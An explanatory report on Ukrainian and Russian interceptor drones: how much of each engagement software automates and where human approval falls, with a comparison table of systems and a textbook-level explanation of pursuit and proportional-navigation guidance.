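# Autonomous interception and dogfighting between small drones, and the limits of human control

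## What are interceptor drones, and what does it mean for a human to be in or on the loop?

An interceptor drone is an unmanned aircraft that destroys another drone in flight, usually by ramming it or exploding beside it. Interceptors came into mass use in the war between Russia and Ukraine because Russia launches far more cheap attack drones than Ukraine has missiles to shoot them down. On some interceptors, software now flies the final approach to the target, and on a few it does much more. How much control this leaves to people on the ground depends on the stage of the flight.

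### The FPV drone and its pilot

Many interceptors descend from the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that usually has four propellers. Its camera sends live video to the pilot's goggles, and the pilot steers with a handheld controller. The pilot sees only what the camera shows, which is roughly the view from the drone's nose.

Ukrainian units use the FPV drone as a general-purpose airframe. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that describes the situation in about 2024, lists the same airframe as an attack drone, a bomber, a scout and a radio relay, depending on what the unit fits to it. Companies also sell target recognition and navigation software as separate modules that work on many kinds of drone, so automation has spread one function at a time, without anyone first having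 to build a fully autonomous aircraft.

Most drones depend on an unbroken radio link to an operator, and they crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026). That vulnerability is one good reason to let software finish the flight, but it also makes the software harder to supervise, because an order to stop has to travel over the same link.

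Today's interceptors are either multicopters or fixed-wing aircraft, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026), which reports from a visit to a training centre. Multicopters take off vertically, handle much like ordinary FPV drones and can reach 350 or even 400 km/h, but their batteries soon run down. Fixed-wing interceptors look like model aeroplanes and take off from a catapult. They reach only 160 to 180 km/h, but can stay up for over an hour and climb higher. Neither type needs a pilot nearby. Some of the best pilots now fly over an internet link from anywhere in the country, switching between video feeds, while a ground crew sets up the drones and antennas.

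### Three kinds of target

The best-known target of interceptor drones is the one-way attack drone, which destroys itself in its attack. Russia's main type is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds itself and calls the Geran. Most follow a programmed route, and they are large enough to show up well on radar. Decoys such as the Gerbera fly among them to draw fire. Newer versions of the Shahed have jet engines instead of propellers and are much harder to catch.

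Reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan and the Zala watch the front, typically from an altitude of 2,000 to 5,000 metres. They are slow, which makes them suitable targets for fixed-wing interceptors, but small enough to escape radar detection.

Other FPV drones are the third kind of target, and the most poorly documented. They are small, and their pilots can react. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), counted more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones neutralised that month. It does not divide them by type or by the weapon used, so it is unclear how many were FPV drones and how many of those were stopped by another drone.

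In practice, one crew may face several kinds of drone. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU's Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs* credits the interceptor crews of a single special operations centre with downing 2,220 drones in 2025, including Shaheds, Orlans and smaller strike drones.

### How drone-against-drone combat grew

Pilots first improvised by ramming reconnaissance aircraft with ordinary FPV drones, a specialist at the charity that runs the training centre told Ukrainska Pravda. According to Gwara Media (2026), crews began using interceptors at scale in 2024, after volunteer groups and charities raised money for purpose-built machines, and in 2025 they began intercepting attack drones too.

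Interceptors and their targets have competed on speed from the start. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes the first interceptor to bring down a Shahed, in early 2025. Four months later it was useless, because the Russians had raised the Shahed's speed from 170 km/h to more than 200. Ukrainian makers responded with interceptors that fly at up to 300 km/h. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. The number reached 2,730 in September.

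Production of interceptor drones has also grown. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts one year's output at 100,000 interceptors, and the armed forces received twice as many in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. By April, about a thousand interceptor crews were active.

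Officials count different things when they report how many drones interceptors shoot down. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that interceptors downed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Russia launched only about 6,500 Shaheds and other long-range drones that month, so most of the 33,000 must have been small battlefield drones. The share of long-range drones shot down is a better measure of how well cities are defended. A senior air force commander told Reuters in April that interceptors were bringing down 40% of them, up from around 25% in the winter. Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv* gives a higher figure, but it covers only the capital and its outskirts in February.

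The latest overall interception rates combine guns, missiles, jamming, fighter aircraft and interceptor drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports the figures Ukraine's commander-in-chief gave on 6 December 2026, which were at least 80% for jet-powered drones and 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds. Official figures for a single week in late November were slightly lower, at 77% and 91%, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The rate for jet-powered drones was about 55% in September. Interceptor drones can account for only part of the improvement since then, because F-16 fighters alone account for 40% of the jet-powered drones.

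Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds over September and October 2022, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. In October 2026, the ministry counted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and another 4,455 propeller-driven ones and decoys.

Interceptor drones are attractive mainly because they cost far less than missiles. According to Air Force Times (2026), a missile for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million and one for the smaller NASAMS about $1 million, while an interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000. Ukrainska Pravda found even lower prices on the state-backed online market, from about $1,140 to $2,275. Estimates of the Shahed's cost range from $35,000 to $100,000. The security council puts the interceptors' success rate above 60%. If that means six kills for every ten launches, a kill with $5,000 drones costs roughly $8,300, well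 under the lowest estimate for a Shahed.

Some nights are worse than average. One platoon commander told Reuters about a night when ten launches failed to find a single Shahed. He also thought it would be worth using fifty interceptors to stop one Shahed, given what a Shahed can destroy. At $2,000 each, fifty interceptors cost $100,000, which may be more than the Shahed cost to build but is still a thirtieth of the price of a Patriot missile.

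Interceptor drones are cheap, but defending with them takes many people. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), a commentary from a London defence institute, places interceptors in the first line of defence, alongside machine-gun teams and shoulder-fired missiles. These cheap weapons save scarce missiles for cruise and ballistic attacks, which the cheap weapons cannot reliably stop. But each team covers only a small area, so the defence needs many teams. An interceptor crew is three or four people, and a country short of soldiers has an obvious motive to let software do some of their work.

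### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to hitting it, missing it or breaking off.

The first step is detection, mostly by radar. Ground stations pick up a drone tens of kilometres away and measure its position and height. They later track the interceptor too, so the crew can see both on one screen. Some Shaheds now fly as low as 100 metres, where trees and hills hide them from radar until they are almost overhead.

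Officers from different units then decide which weapon should deal with which drone, working in situation centres that receive data from dozens of radars. Each interceptor crew has its own zone. At this point the target is usually a dot on a screen, labelled with a type and a course but with no picture.

A multicopter on its pad takes about a minute to launch and a fixed-wing aircraft takes about fifteen, so crews facing a group of Shaheds use multicopters.

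The pilot flies towards the dot, with directions from a navigator watching the radar, to get close enough for the interceptor's own camera to find the target. One pilot said in ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026) that crews have about ten minutes from take-off to intercept. Fog or low cloud can prevent an interception even when the radar picture is good.

An interceptor first flies toward a location. Lock-on is the moment when its software starts following one particular object as its target. The pilot may mark the object in the camera picture, or recognition software may pick it out by matching it against a target profile. This profile is the set of features, such as shape, heat or speed, by which a system recognises what it may attack. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions, but those figures date from about 2024 and are not specific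 to airborne targets.

Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch, after lock-on. Many interceptors have neither lock-on nor terminal guidance, so the pilot flies by hand until the two aircraft meet. Where the software is present, it can take over completely. The software of the Ukrainian firm Yartura takes total control in this phase and, after a miss, turns the aircraft round and attacks again until it hits, according to *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor*, which sUAS News published in 2026. This claim comes from the company's own press text, which gives no trial results.

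The engagement ends in an impact, a miss or an abort. A fixed-wing interceptor can break off, land and fly again; one unit launched and recovered the same aircraft fifty times without finding anything to attack. A multicopter's crew has a practical reason to continue the attack, because the drone may lack the battery for a second attempt and is dangerous to land with explosives aboard.

### In, on and out of the loop

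In engineering, a control loop is a cycle in which a system observes, decides, acts and observes again. The three common labels for human control describe where a person stands in relation to that cycle.

With a **human in the loop**, the attack does not go ahead unless a person approves it. Similarly, some bank payments do not go through unless the customer confirms them on a phone.

With a **human on the loop**, the attack goes ahead unless a supervising person stops it in time. In the same way, a self-parking car continues to park unless the driver brakes, even if the driver has fallen asleep.

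With a **human out of the loop**, no person approves the individual attack or can stop it once the system is activated. A car's airbag works this way. The driver readies the airbag by starting the car, but nobody approves or can stop its inflation in a particular crash.

The practical difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. Inattention, a frozen screen or a lost signal prevents the attack if the human is in the loop, but allows it to proceed if the human is on the loop. A supervisor who can't stop the attack before the collision is out of the loop, even if the manual describes them as on it.

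Writers on these weapons do not always distinguish the two labels. CSIS, describing Ukrainian practice in about 2024, counts an operator's ability to override automatic functions as "human-in-the-loop". By the definitions above, that ability puts the operator on the loop, because being in the loop means that the operator's approval is required.

A more serious problem is that each label describes a single step, but people tend to apply it to a whole weapon. In June 2026 Ukraine announced that an interceptor had downed a Shahed with 95% of the process automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) takes its title from the single click that remained. Where that click falls in the sequence and what the operator can see at that point matter much more than the percentage.

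The human's role can change during a single interceptor flight. If a person approves the attack when the target is chosen, there is a human in the loop for that step. While the interceptor flies out, the crew is on the loop because they can watch the radar and call it back. Then the software locks on and steers. If jamming has cut the link, or if only a second or two remains, no one can stop the collision, and the human is out of the loop for that last stretch.

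The approving click could also come late in the interception. Ukrainska Pravda describes the manufacturers' goal as an interceptor that takes off, reaches the target and identifies it by itself, then attacks once it receives a command. A person still gives one approval, but it is for attacking an object the camera has already found, whereas an early click may approve no more than the pursuit of a radar track. The term "human in the loop" accurately describes both designs but doesn't distinguish between them.

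Launch may be the next step to be automated. One pilot currently handles one engagement at a time, according to DroneXL (2026). The Ukrainian maker SkyFall says it is already testing interceptors that take off automatically when radar detects an attack, so that a single pilot could oversee several engagements at once.

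## What does the operator still do in today's interceptors?

In all the well-documented interceptors, a person still gives the order to attack. The models differ in how much of the flying that person does and what they can see when they give the order. On the simplest models, a pilot steers until the collision. On others, software flies the last kilometre or so, and on the newest it also handles take-off and the flight towards the target.

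Most of the detail comes from manufacturers and the ministries that buy from them. The main exceptions are the P1-SUN and the Bumblebee V2, which outside reporters have watched fly.

### Flying by hand

The Sting, a quadcopter from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, is the usual example of a hand-flown interceptor. DroneXL (2026) describes a pilot in goggles who flies it into a Shahed and detonates it manually. The pilot judges from the camera feed whether the object is a Shahed and, as long as the radio link holds, can turn away at any point before the collision.

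Some Stings may have AI guidance to help the pilot. Unmanned Airspace's *Wild Hornets' Sting interceptor reaches 315 km/h, shoots down over 200 Shaheds* reported in October 2025 that the drone had an AI guidance system, months before DroneXL called it a manual platform. Both could be right if Wild Hornets installs the software in only some batches, but that is a guess. Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026) reports that the company also has a faster model, the STING S, which is moving toward mass production after its first kills against jet-powered drones.

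Flying an interceptor by hand is hard. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers, describe the course they took in Ukraine on SkyFall's P1-SUN interceptor. Most of the students had just finished three weeks of FPV training, but nearly half the class failed the entry test, an obstacle course that each student could try twice without a warm-up. Those who passed worked in pairs to fly ten-kilometre loops. The pilot had to steer while changing camera positions, radio power and flight modes in the right order. The navigator managed the route and directed the pilot, and from the fourth day also kept the antenna pointed at the drone. Bower and Martire think the navigator should ideally be the more experienced of the two.

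They consider even this simple compared with the work around the flight, such as coordinating with other units, locating the threat and avoiding friendly drones. Software that flies the last kilometre does not do that work.

### Flying from far away

Wild Hornets has built a remote-control system, Hornet Vision Ctrl, for pilots who are far from the launch site. They can work from an apartment or a hotel room, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine firm tests 2,000 km drone intercept control system*. In April 2026 the company announced a record distance of 2,000 km.

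Reports differ on where the pilot was during that flight. The Kyiv Independent placed the operator in northern Ukraine, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Dyki Shershni video shows Sting interceptor drone being controlled from 2,000 km* (2026) quotes the company's own statement that the Sting was in northern Ukraine and the pilot was in another country. The company's statement is the better evidence, though it did not say what the target was or when the flight took place. The reports therefore show that a pilot can steer a Sting from 2,000 km away, but not that anyone has shot down a drone from that distance.

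Wild Hornets does claim kills from shorter distances, including two Shaheds that one pilot destroyed from 500 km away. By July 2026 it counted more than 1,000 drones downed by remotely flown Stings, including over 600 around Kyiv and over 350 in the Odesa region, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces pilots down first 1,000 Russian drones*.

A pilot who flies a Sting from a hotel room makes every decision that a pilot in a dugout would make. Remote control is therefore different from autonomy, although in both cases nobody near the launch site is flying the drone. But flying remotely makes the attack depend on a much longer connection. In October, Starlink satellite disruptions were threatening Ukraine's gains against jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). Such disruptions could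 interrupt remote piloting.

### Handing over the final approach

The LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, is an interceptor with terminal guidance. The pilot flies it out by hand. From up to 2 km away, depending on the weather, the software highlights an object in the camera picture. The pilot checks that the object is the target and presses a button marked Intercept, and the drone then steers itself to it. This sequence comes from the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media, as relayed in *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* (2026). All LITAVRs built since March 2026 have the system, and F-Drones is upgrading the older ones.

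Accounts differ on what the pilot can do after pressing the button. Defender Media writes that the pilot can still control the thrust and set off the explosion. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, the pilot controls only the speed and everything else is automatic. The ministry also says the software identifies the target, and doesn't mention the pilot's visual check before the attack, though it may have left this out for brevity. Neither account describes a command to cancel the attack, but a pilot could presumably let the target get away by cutting the thrust.

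SkyFall has added similar software to the P1-SUN. In June 2026, New York Times reporters watched a demonstration against a replica Shahed, and Low (2026) reposted their dispatch. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot kept flying until the shape was clear on the screen, ordered the system to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor had steered itself close enough to hit the replica, the pilot pressed a button for the final attack.

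The pilot in this demonstration gave two orders, the second at close range with the target in plain view. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) reports them as a single confirmation, after which the drone locks on, tracks and destroys the target. The reporters' account is more detailed and closer to the event. The sources also differ slightly on detection range. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Times, gives 800 metres, while Militarnyi, which spoke to SkyFall at a Paris arms fair, gives up to 1 km in *P1-SUN Long* (2026).

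The demonstration was not typical of how crews used the P1-SUN at the time. DroneXL reports that SkyFall told the Times its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions overall, so AI assisted in a few per cent at most.

Other Ukrainian makers divide the work in much the same way. On the ZIRKA interceptor, the software finds the target, follows it and corrects the course, but the operator makes the lock-on decision, according to 24 Канал's *Український дрон навчили самостійно переслідувати реактивні "Шахеди"* (2026). Its developers want the next version to reach the target area by itself.

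The Merops, one of two such interceptors made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, is a fixed-wing aircraft for use against Shaheds that can home on radio signals, radar or heat (Defense News, 2026). It needs a commander, a pilot and two technicians, who train for about two weeks (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*). Even with automatic homing, this crew is no smaller than a Ukrainian one.

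The company's other interceptor, the Bumblebee, is a quadcopter that rams small drones, and the US military has tested it in front of journalists. Soldiers flew the first version into its target by hand. An army spokesman said in SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (2026) that on the second version, the operator pushes a button for the final run and the drone locks on and flies itself. At the time, in April, the U.S. Department of War (2026) still described autonomous target identification as under development.

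A reporter from the defence publisher Janes watched Army Rangers fly the Bumblebee V2 in July. According to *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026), the drone can hold its position while the operator tries to lock onto the target. The software then controls the speed during the attack, which used to be the hardest part for soldiers, and the operator makes only small adjustments. In one low-altitude attempt, the drone locked on and then lost its target. An operator said the software has trouble picking out a drone against trees. In a handful of other attempts, it flew close and missed before eventually hitting. The senior enlisted adviser of the task force running the trial said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

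In the army's article about the same week of training, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, Scher (2026) mentions none of these failures. Scher writes that the drone autonomously tracks and intercepts targets "with operator oversight". The operator has to obtain the lock and push the button, which puts a human in the loop rather than on the loop, as that phrase suggests. Scher also mentions a three-year, $500 million contract that the military awarded in May, two months before the trial that Janes watched.

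### Handing over the whole flight

Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026) confirms that the interceptor behind Ukraine's 95% announcement comes from MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) summarises an interview in which MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, explained how it works. One button launches the fixed-wing drone, which climbs to a set altitude and waits. The operator watches a radar-fed display, selects a target and presses Start. The operator can choose the speed and manner of approach, but the autopilot flies the drone. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch partner finds the Shahed in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

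The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes much the same process. The operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the system then identifies the enemy drone by itself. The operator therefore approves the attack before the interceptor's camera has found anything. On the LITAVR with terminal guidance, by contrast, approval comes after the pilot has seen the target.

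DroneXL's later article adds a final strike order to the MaXon sequence. That would make it a very different system, because a person could then check the target before the attack. Neither Solntsev, the ministry, nor DroneXL's earlier article mentions such an order. DroneXL most likely confused the MaXon system with the P1-SUN, which the later article also covers.

The operator may have a second chance to intervene. Brave1, the state-backed technology cluster that supported MaXon, says the operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. The article calls this a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard, but cancelling is on-the-loop control, and the operator is in the loop only for the earlier order. The operator also might not be able to cancel in time.

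The date of the first kills is uncertain. DroneXL puts the first confirmed interceptions on 8 June, the day of the minister's announcement, but UNITED24 Media reports that on 22 May Brave1 had already described successful combat trials.

In July 2026 F-Drones showed a new version of the LITAVR that it calls fully autonomous. The drone needs only a target's coordinates, which can come from any type of radar. It takes off, catches up with the target and locks on. A few hundred metres away it slows down and follows the target until it receives a final command. The operator presses Start at the beginning and Intercept at the end, and can do so from anywhere in the world, according to RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026). 24 Канал's *Без пілота від злету до перехоплення* (2026) describes the operator's role the same way. Both articles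 are based on the company's presentation, and the drone had not yet undergone combat trials.

"Fully autonomous" here refers to the flying, but a person must still approve the attack, and F-Drones describes the system as human-in-the-loop. Its operator has a better opportunity to check the target than MaXon's, because the second click comes after lock-on. How much that helps depends on whether the operator receives the camera picture as well as the live 2D and 3D display that F-Drones advertises.

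The interceptor must also keep up with its target during the pause before the second click. The ministry gives the LITAVR's top speed as 350 km/h, which is fast enough to follow an ordinary Shahed. DroneXL puts the jet-powered versions at 400 to 500 km/h. A LITAVR could not follow one of these while awaiting approval, so the operator would presumably have to give it earlier.

### Fire and forget

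Russia's Yolka is a small interceptor that a soldier fires from a pistol-like launcher. It carries no explosives and rams its target. It needs no radio link after launch, so neither jamming nor the soldier can stop it. With this "fire-and-forget" design, the soldier decides to fire but has no control during the flight.

It is less clear whether that person also picks the individual target. According to RFE/RL, the operator locks on to a flying drone before launching. In other accounts, the Yolka does this automatically. *OSINT analysts reveal details of Russian interceptor drone that reaches 200 km/h* (Volynskyi, 2026), which summarises an instruction manual released by a Ukrainian analyst, reports that the nose camera acquires the target automatically. *Anti-aircraft gunners launch the "Yolka" drone interceptor with a regular key* (www1.ru, 2026), which draws on a Russian platoon officer's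 account, reports that the onboard equipment captures the target at up to 800 metres.

The Yolka's operator chooses a particular object to attack only if the drone locks on before launch. If it locks on afterwards, the operator chooses only a direction, and the drone attacks whatever its camera picks out there. RFE/RL describes a "purported" leaflet that tells operators to lock on only against a clear or overcast sky, which, if it is genuine, suggests that lock-on comes before launch.

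Published figures for the Yolka's range also differ. The manual gives 1.6 km, while Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, gives about 3 km in Defence Blog's *New specs emerge on mysterious Russian interceptor drone*. At its top speed of 200 km/h, the Yolka would cover the shorter distance in about half a minute. Sources agree more about its weaknesses. It works only in daylight and dry weather, and according to the manual it can lose its target because of glare, sudden manoeuvres or objects in the background.

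The Yolka is hard to place on a scale from manual to autonomous, because nobody can control it after launch, but it also does not search for targets over long distances. A soldier has usually seen the target directly, at a range of a few hundred metres. MaXon's operator can reportedly cancel an interception, but may have seen the target only as a symbol on a screen. The table covers each system from the choice of target onwards.

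| System | Who chooses the target? | Who flies it out? | Who recognises the target on camera? | Who orders the attack, and when? | Who flies the final approach? | Can anyone stop it after that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | Person | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, with the target in view | Pilot | Yes, the pilot, up to the collision |
| LITAVR with terminal guidance | Person | Pilot | Software highlights it, pilot confirms | Pilot, with the target in view | Software; pilot controls speed | Unclear |
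| Bumblebee V2 | Person | Operator | Software, not always correctly | Operator, with the target in view | Software; operator nudges speed | Unclear; the army mentions "operator oversight" |
| P1-SUN with AI | Person | Pilot | Software marks it, pilot checks | Pilot, at close range | Software | Unclear |
| MaXon | Person, from a radar display | Software, after a click | Software | Operator, before the camera has found the target | Software | Yes, according to Brave1 |
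| LITAVR, July 2026 version | Unclear; radar supplies the coordinates | Software, after a click | Software | Operator, a few hundred metres from the target | Software | Unclear |
| Yolka | Person, by eye | Software, after a person fires it | Accounts differ | Operator, by firing | Software | No |

### What does the 95% count?

The ministry says that MaXon's technology automates 95% of "the full interception cycle", from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed, but does not say whether that means 95% of the steps or of the time. If it means steps, a single human step would imply a cycle of twenty, and nobody has published a list of them. If it means time, the human share of a ten-minute flight would be thirty seconds. That is much longer than a click takes, though choosing the target might take that long.

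Defence Blog reports the result differently, as "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor manual corrections. This could mean 5 to 10% of the interceptions needed a pilot's help, or that pilots did a small part of the flying in each. Either way, the figure measures how often people had to touch the controls and has little to do with who chose the target. Solntsev speaks of "several" confirmed kills. It takes at least twenty attempts to distinguish a 95% success rate from a perfect one, so the figure is either a rough impression or based on many more flights than the confirmed kills.

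The count also depends on where the cycle starts. If it starts at launch, the count leaves out the people who watch the radar and assign targets to crews, and it may leave out the choice of target. In Solntsev's account, the drone is already in the air when the operator selects a Shahed, so the choice falls within the cycle. But Euromaidan Press quotes the minister as saying that the operator selects the target with one click and the drone then flies to intercept, which would put the choice before launch and outside the cycle. The remaining 5% would then have to be something else, perhaps the pilots' corrections.

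The ministry's 95% figure, however it was calculated, measures the share of work that is automated. Choosing the target takes very little work, but it is still the most important decision because everything the software does afterwards follows from it. TechRadar's *First UAVs that can stalk and kill Russian Shahed drones autonomously* points out that decoys, civilian aircraft and friendly drones may share the sky with the Shaheds. If the operator selects the wrong track, the recognition software might reject the object when the camera finds it, or the operator might notice and cancel. Otherwise, the software will continue the interception against the wrong target.

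Nobody outside the programme has shown how well the software would perform in such a case. TechRadar notes that no independent technical assessment of the interceptor is public, and that little is known about its kill rate beyond official statements. Two months before the announcement, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality" because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and temperamental AI models. MaXon's reported kills weaken the operational objection, and the drone's price of about $3,500 partly addresses the economic one, but that price doesn't include the radar network that finds the target.

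MaXon next aims to let one operator run several launch stations in different places. Each interception could still be 95% automated, with a person choosing every target, but that person would have less time for each choice. DroneXL notes that nobody has said on the record what happens to the steps done by humans when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can approve attacks on them.

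## How does an interceptor steer itself into a moving drone?

After lock-on, a self-guiding interceptor repeats a short cycle until it hits the target, misses it or loses sight of it. The camera takes a picture, software finds the target in the picture and works out its direction, and a steering rule sets the turn. These steering rules were developed decades ago for guided missiles. Drones costing a few thousand dollars now apply them using one small camera, which shows a target's direction but not its distance.

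### The steering cycle

A detection program searches each picture for anything that resembles the drones in its training examples. It draws a box around each match and gives it a confidence score. The examples need to look like real combat, and DroneXL reports that SkyFall trained the P1-SUN's software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, because the company could not have flown enough replicas.

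The position of the box gives the target's direction. A target in the middle of the picture is straight ahead, and one near the left edge is a known number of degrees to the left. But the camera is usually fixed to the airframe, so the target also moves across the picture whenever the interceptor turns. Motion sensors measure that turn, and the software has to subtract it to tell whether the direction to the target has really changed. Many missiles avoid part of this problem by using a sensor on a swivelling mount, which keeps pointing at the target while the missile's body turns.

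Detection fails in some pictures, so most systems add a filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the target's direction by predicting the next value and correcting it when a new detection arrives. The interceptor in *ISB-NMPC* (2026), an experimental quadcopter that steers by direction alone, takes 30 pictures a second and uses a filter to supply directions in between. At that rate, an interceptor closing at 60 m/s would get two metres nearer to its target between pictures.

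The steering rule then sets the turn, and the flight controller carries it out by changing the motor speeds or moving the control surfaces. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) distinguishes position-based methods, which estimate where the target is in space and then steer towards that position, from image-based methods, which convert the target's place in the picture directly into steering commands.

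### Flying at the target or ahead of it

The simplest steering rule is pure pursuit, which means keeping the interceptor pointed at the target. This works if the interceptor is fast enough. But because the target keeps moving, the interceptor flies a curve and usually ends up behind the target.

An interceptor reaches a moving drone sooner by flying towards the place where the two will meet than by flying straight at the drone. It can do this without calculating where that place is, by following a rule that sailors use to avoid collisions. If another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide, because only the distance between them is changing, and if it keeps shrinking it must reach zero. To hit the drone, the interceptor turns until the drone's bearing stops changing.

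Suppose a drone is crossing in front of the interceptor, at right angles to the line of sight, at 50 m/s. That is 180 km/h, a little slower than a propeller-driven Shahed. The interceptor flies at 80 m/s. To hold the bearing constant, it must move sideways as fast as the target does, so it has to aim ahead of the target by an angle θ for which

80 × sin θ = 50.

This gives sin θ = 0.625, so θ is about 39 degrees. The interceptor closes the gap at 80 × cos 39°, or about 62 m/s. If the two start 500 metres apart, they meet after eight seconds, when the target has flown 400 metres and the interceptor 640.

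With pure pursuit from the same starting point, the standard formula for a pursuit curve gives a time of 500 × 80 / (80² − 50²), or about 10.3 seconds, and the interceptor flies 820 metres. Its closing speed drops from 80 m/s at the start to 30 m/s at the end, when it is directly behind the target.

Two seconds hardly matter against a slow target, but chasing a fast one from behind may be hopeless. In Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*, the commander of a Ukrainian anti-drone squadron describes an interceptor flying at 310 km/h after a drone flying at 300. Closing a one-kilometre gap would take six minutes and 31 kilometres of flight, and the commander says the battery runs out first. Crews therefore want an interceptor at least 25% faster than its target.

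An interceptor can hit a faster target by aiming ahead of it, provided the target is coming towards the interceptor. An interceptor that flies at 350 km/h, like the LITAVR, can hold a constant bearing to a jet-powered drone flying at 450 km/h only if the drone's course points to within about 51 degrees of the interceptor. At a wider angle, the drone moves sideways faster than the interceptor can fly. Better software therefore can't make up for a crew being badly placed at launch.

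### Proportional navigation

The 39-degree calculation requires the target's speed and course, which an interceptor rarely has. Proportional navigation, the most common steering rule for homing missiles, gets to roughly the same course by reacting to the rotation of the line of sight. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, give the textbook version, which in slightly simplified notation is

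a = N × V × ω.

Here, a is the sideways acceleration that the software commands, N is a constant that the designer chooses, V is the closing speed and ω is the rate at which the line of sight rotates. The faster the line of sight rotates, the harder the interceptor turns in that direction.

Suppose the interceptor in the example above starts by flying straight at the target. The target is 500 metres away and moving sideways at 50 m/s, so the line of sight initially rotates at 0.1 radians, or nearly six degrees, per second. Under the rule, the interceptor turns towards the side the target is moving to. As it turns, its own sideways speed increases, so the line of sight rotates more slowly and the turn command weakens. Once the two sideways speeds match, the rotation stops and the interceptor flies straight. Its final heading is slightly less than 39 degrees ahead of the line of sight, because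 that line has rotated slightly by then and the target no longer crosses it at a right angle.

Palumbo and colleagues say the rule has lasted because it is simple and requires little information about the target's motion. They show that a hit is guaranteed if the line of sight does not rotate, the distance is shrinking, and the interceptor can match any acceleration of the target along the line of sight. Their derivation assumes the missile responds instantly to commands, but a real aircraft takes time to bank or tilt. If the target turns late, the line of sight starts rotating again and the interceptor has little time to stop it.

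A cheap interceptor may have trouble measuring V, the closing speed. A radar seeker can measure it from the change in frequency of the returning signal, but a passive infrared sensor or an ordinary camera has difficulty doing so. A ground station can send the closing speed to the interceptor by radio. Alternatively, the interceptor can use a variant of the rule that replaces closing speed with its own velocity, which its onboard sensors can estimate without any information about the target.

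### What one camera cannot measure

A small drone nearby and a large drone far away can look the same size in a camera image. If the software has the target's true width, it can calculate the distance from the apparent width. If it assumes a width of 1.7 metres and the target is twice as wide, it will estimate half the real distance. The viewing angle also affects the estimate, because a winged aircraft looks much narrower from the side than from directly behind.

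*Observability-Enhanced Target Motion Estimation via Bearing-Box* (Zhang, Ning and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with three cubes that look alike but measure 9, 5.6 and 3 centimetres. An existing program trained on the 5.6-centimetre cube could tell how the cubes were turned but misjudged the distance to the other two. Better recognition does not help, because the picture lacks the information needed to work out the distance.

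Software can work out the distance to a target from a series of directions, but only if the observer moves in the right way. If the target's velocity is constant, the observer has to change its own velocity, at least partly sideways to the line of sight. People similarly move their heads to judge how far away an object is. Zhang and colleagues point out that extra sideways movements are hard to fit into an already difficult pursuit and drain a small battery.

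The better an interceptor follows proportional navigation, the harder it is to estimate the target's distance from the interceptor's camera images. The rule aims to stop the line of sight from rotating, and once it does, every image shows the target in the same direction. That direction would be the same whether the collision were two seconds away or ten.

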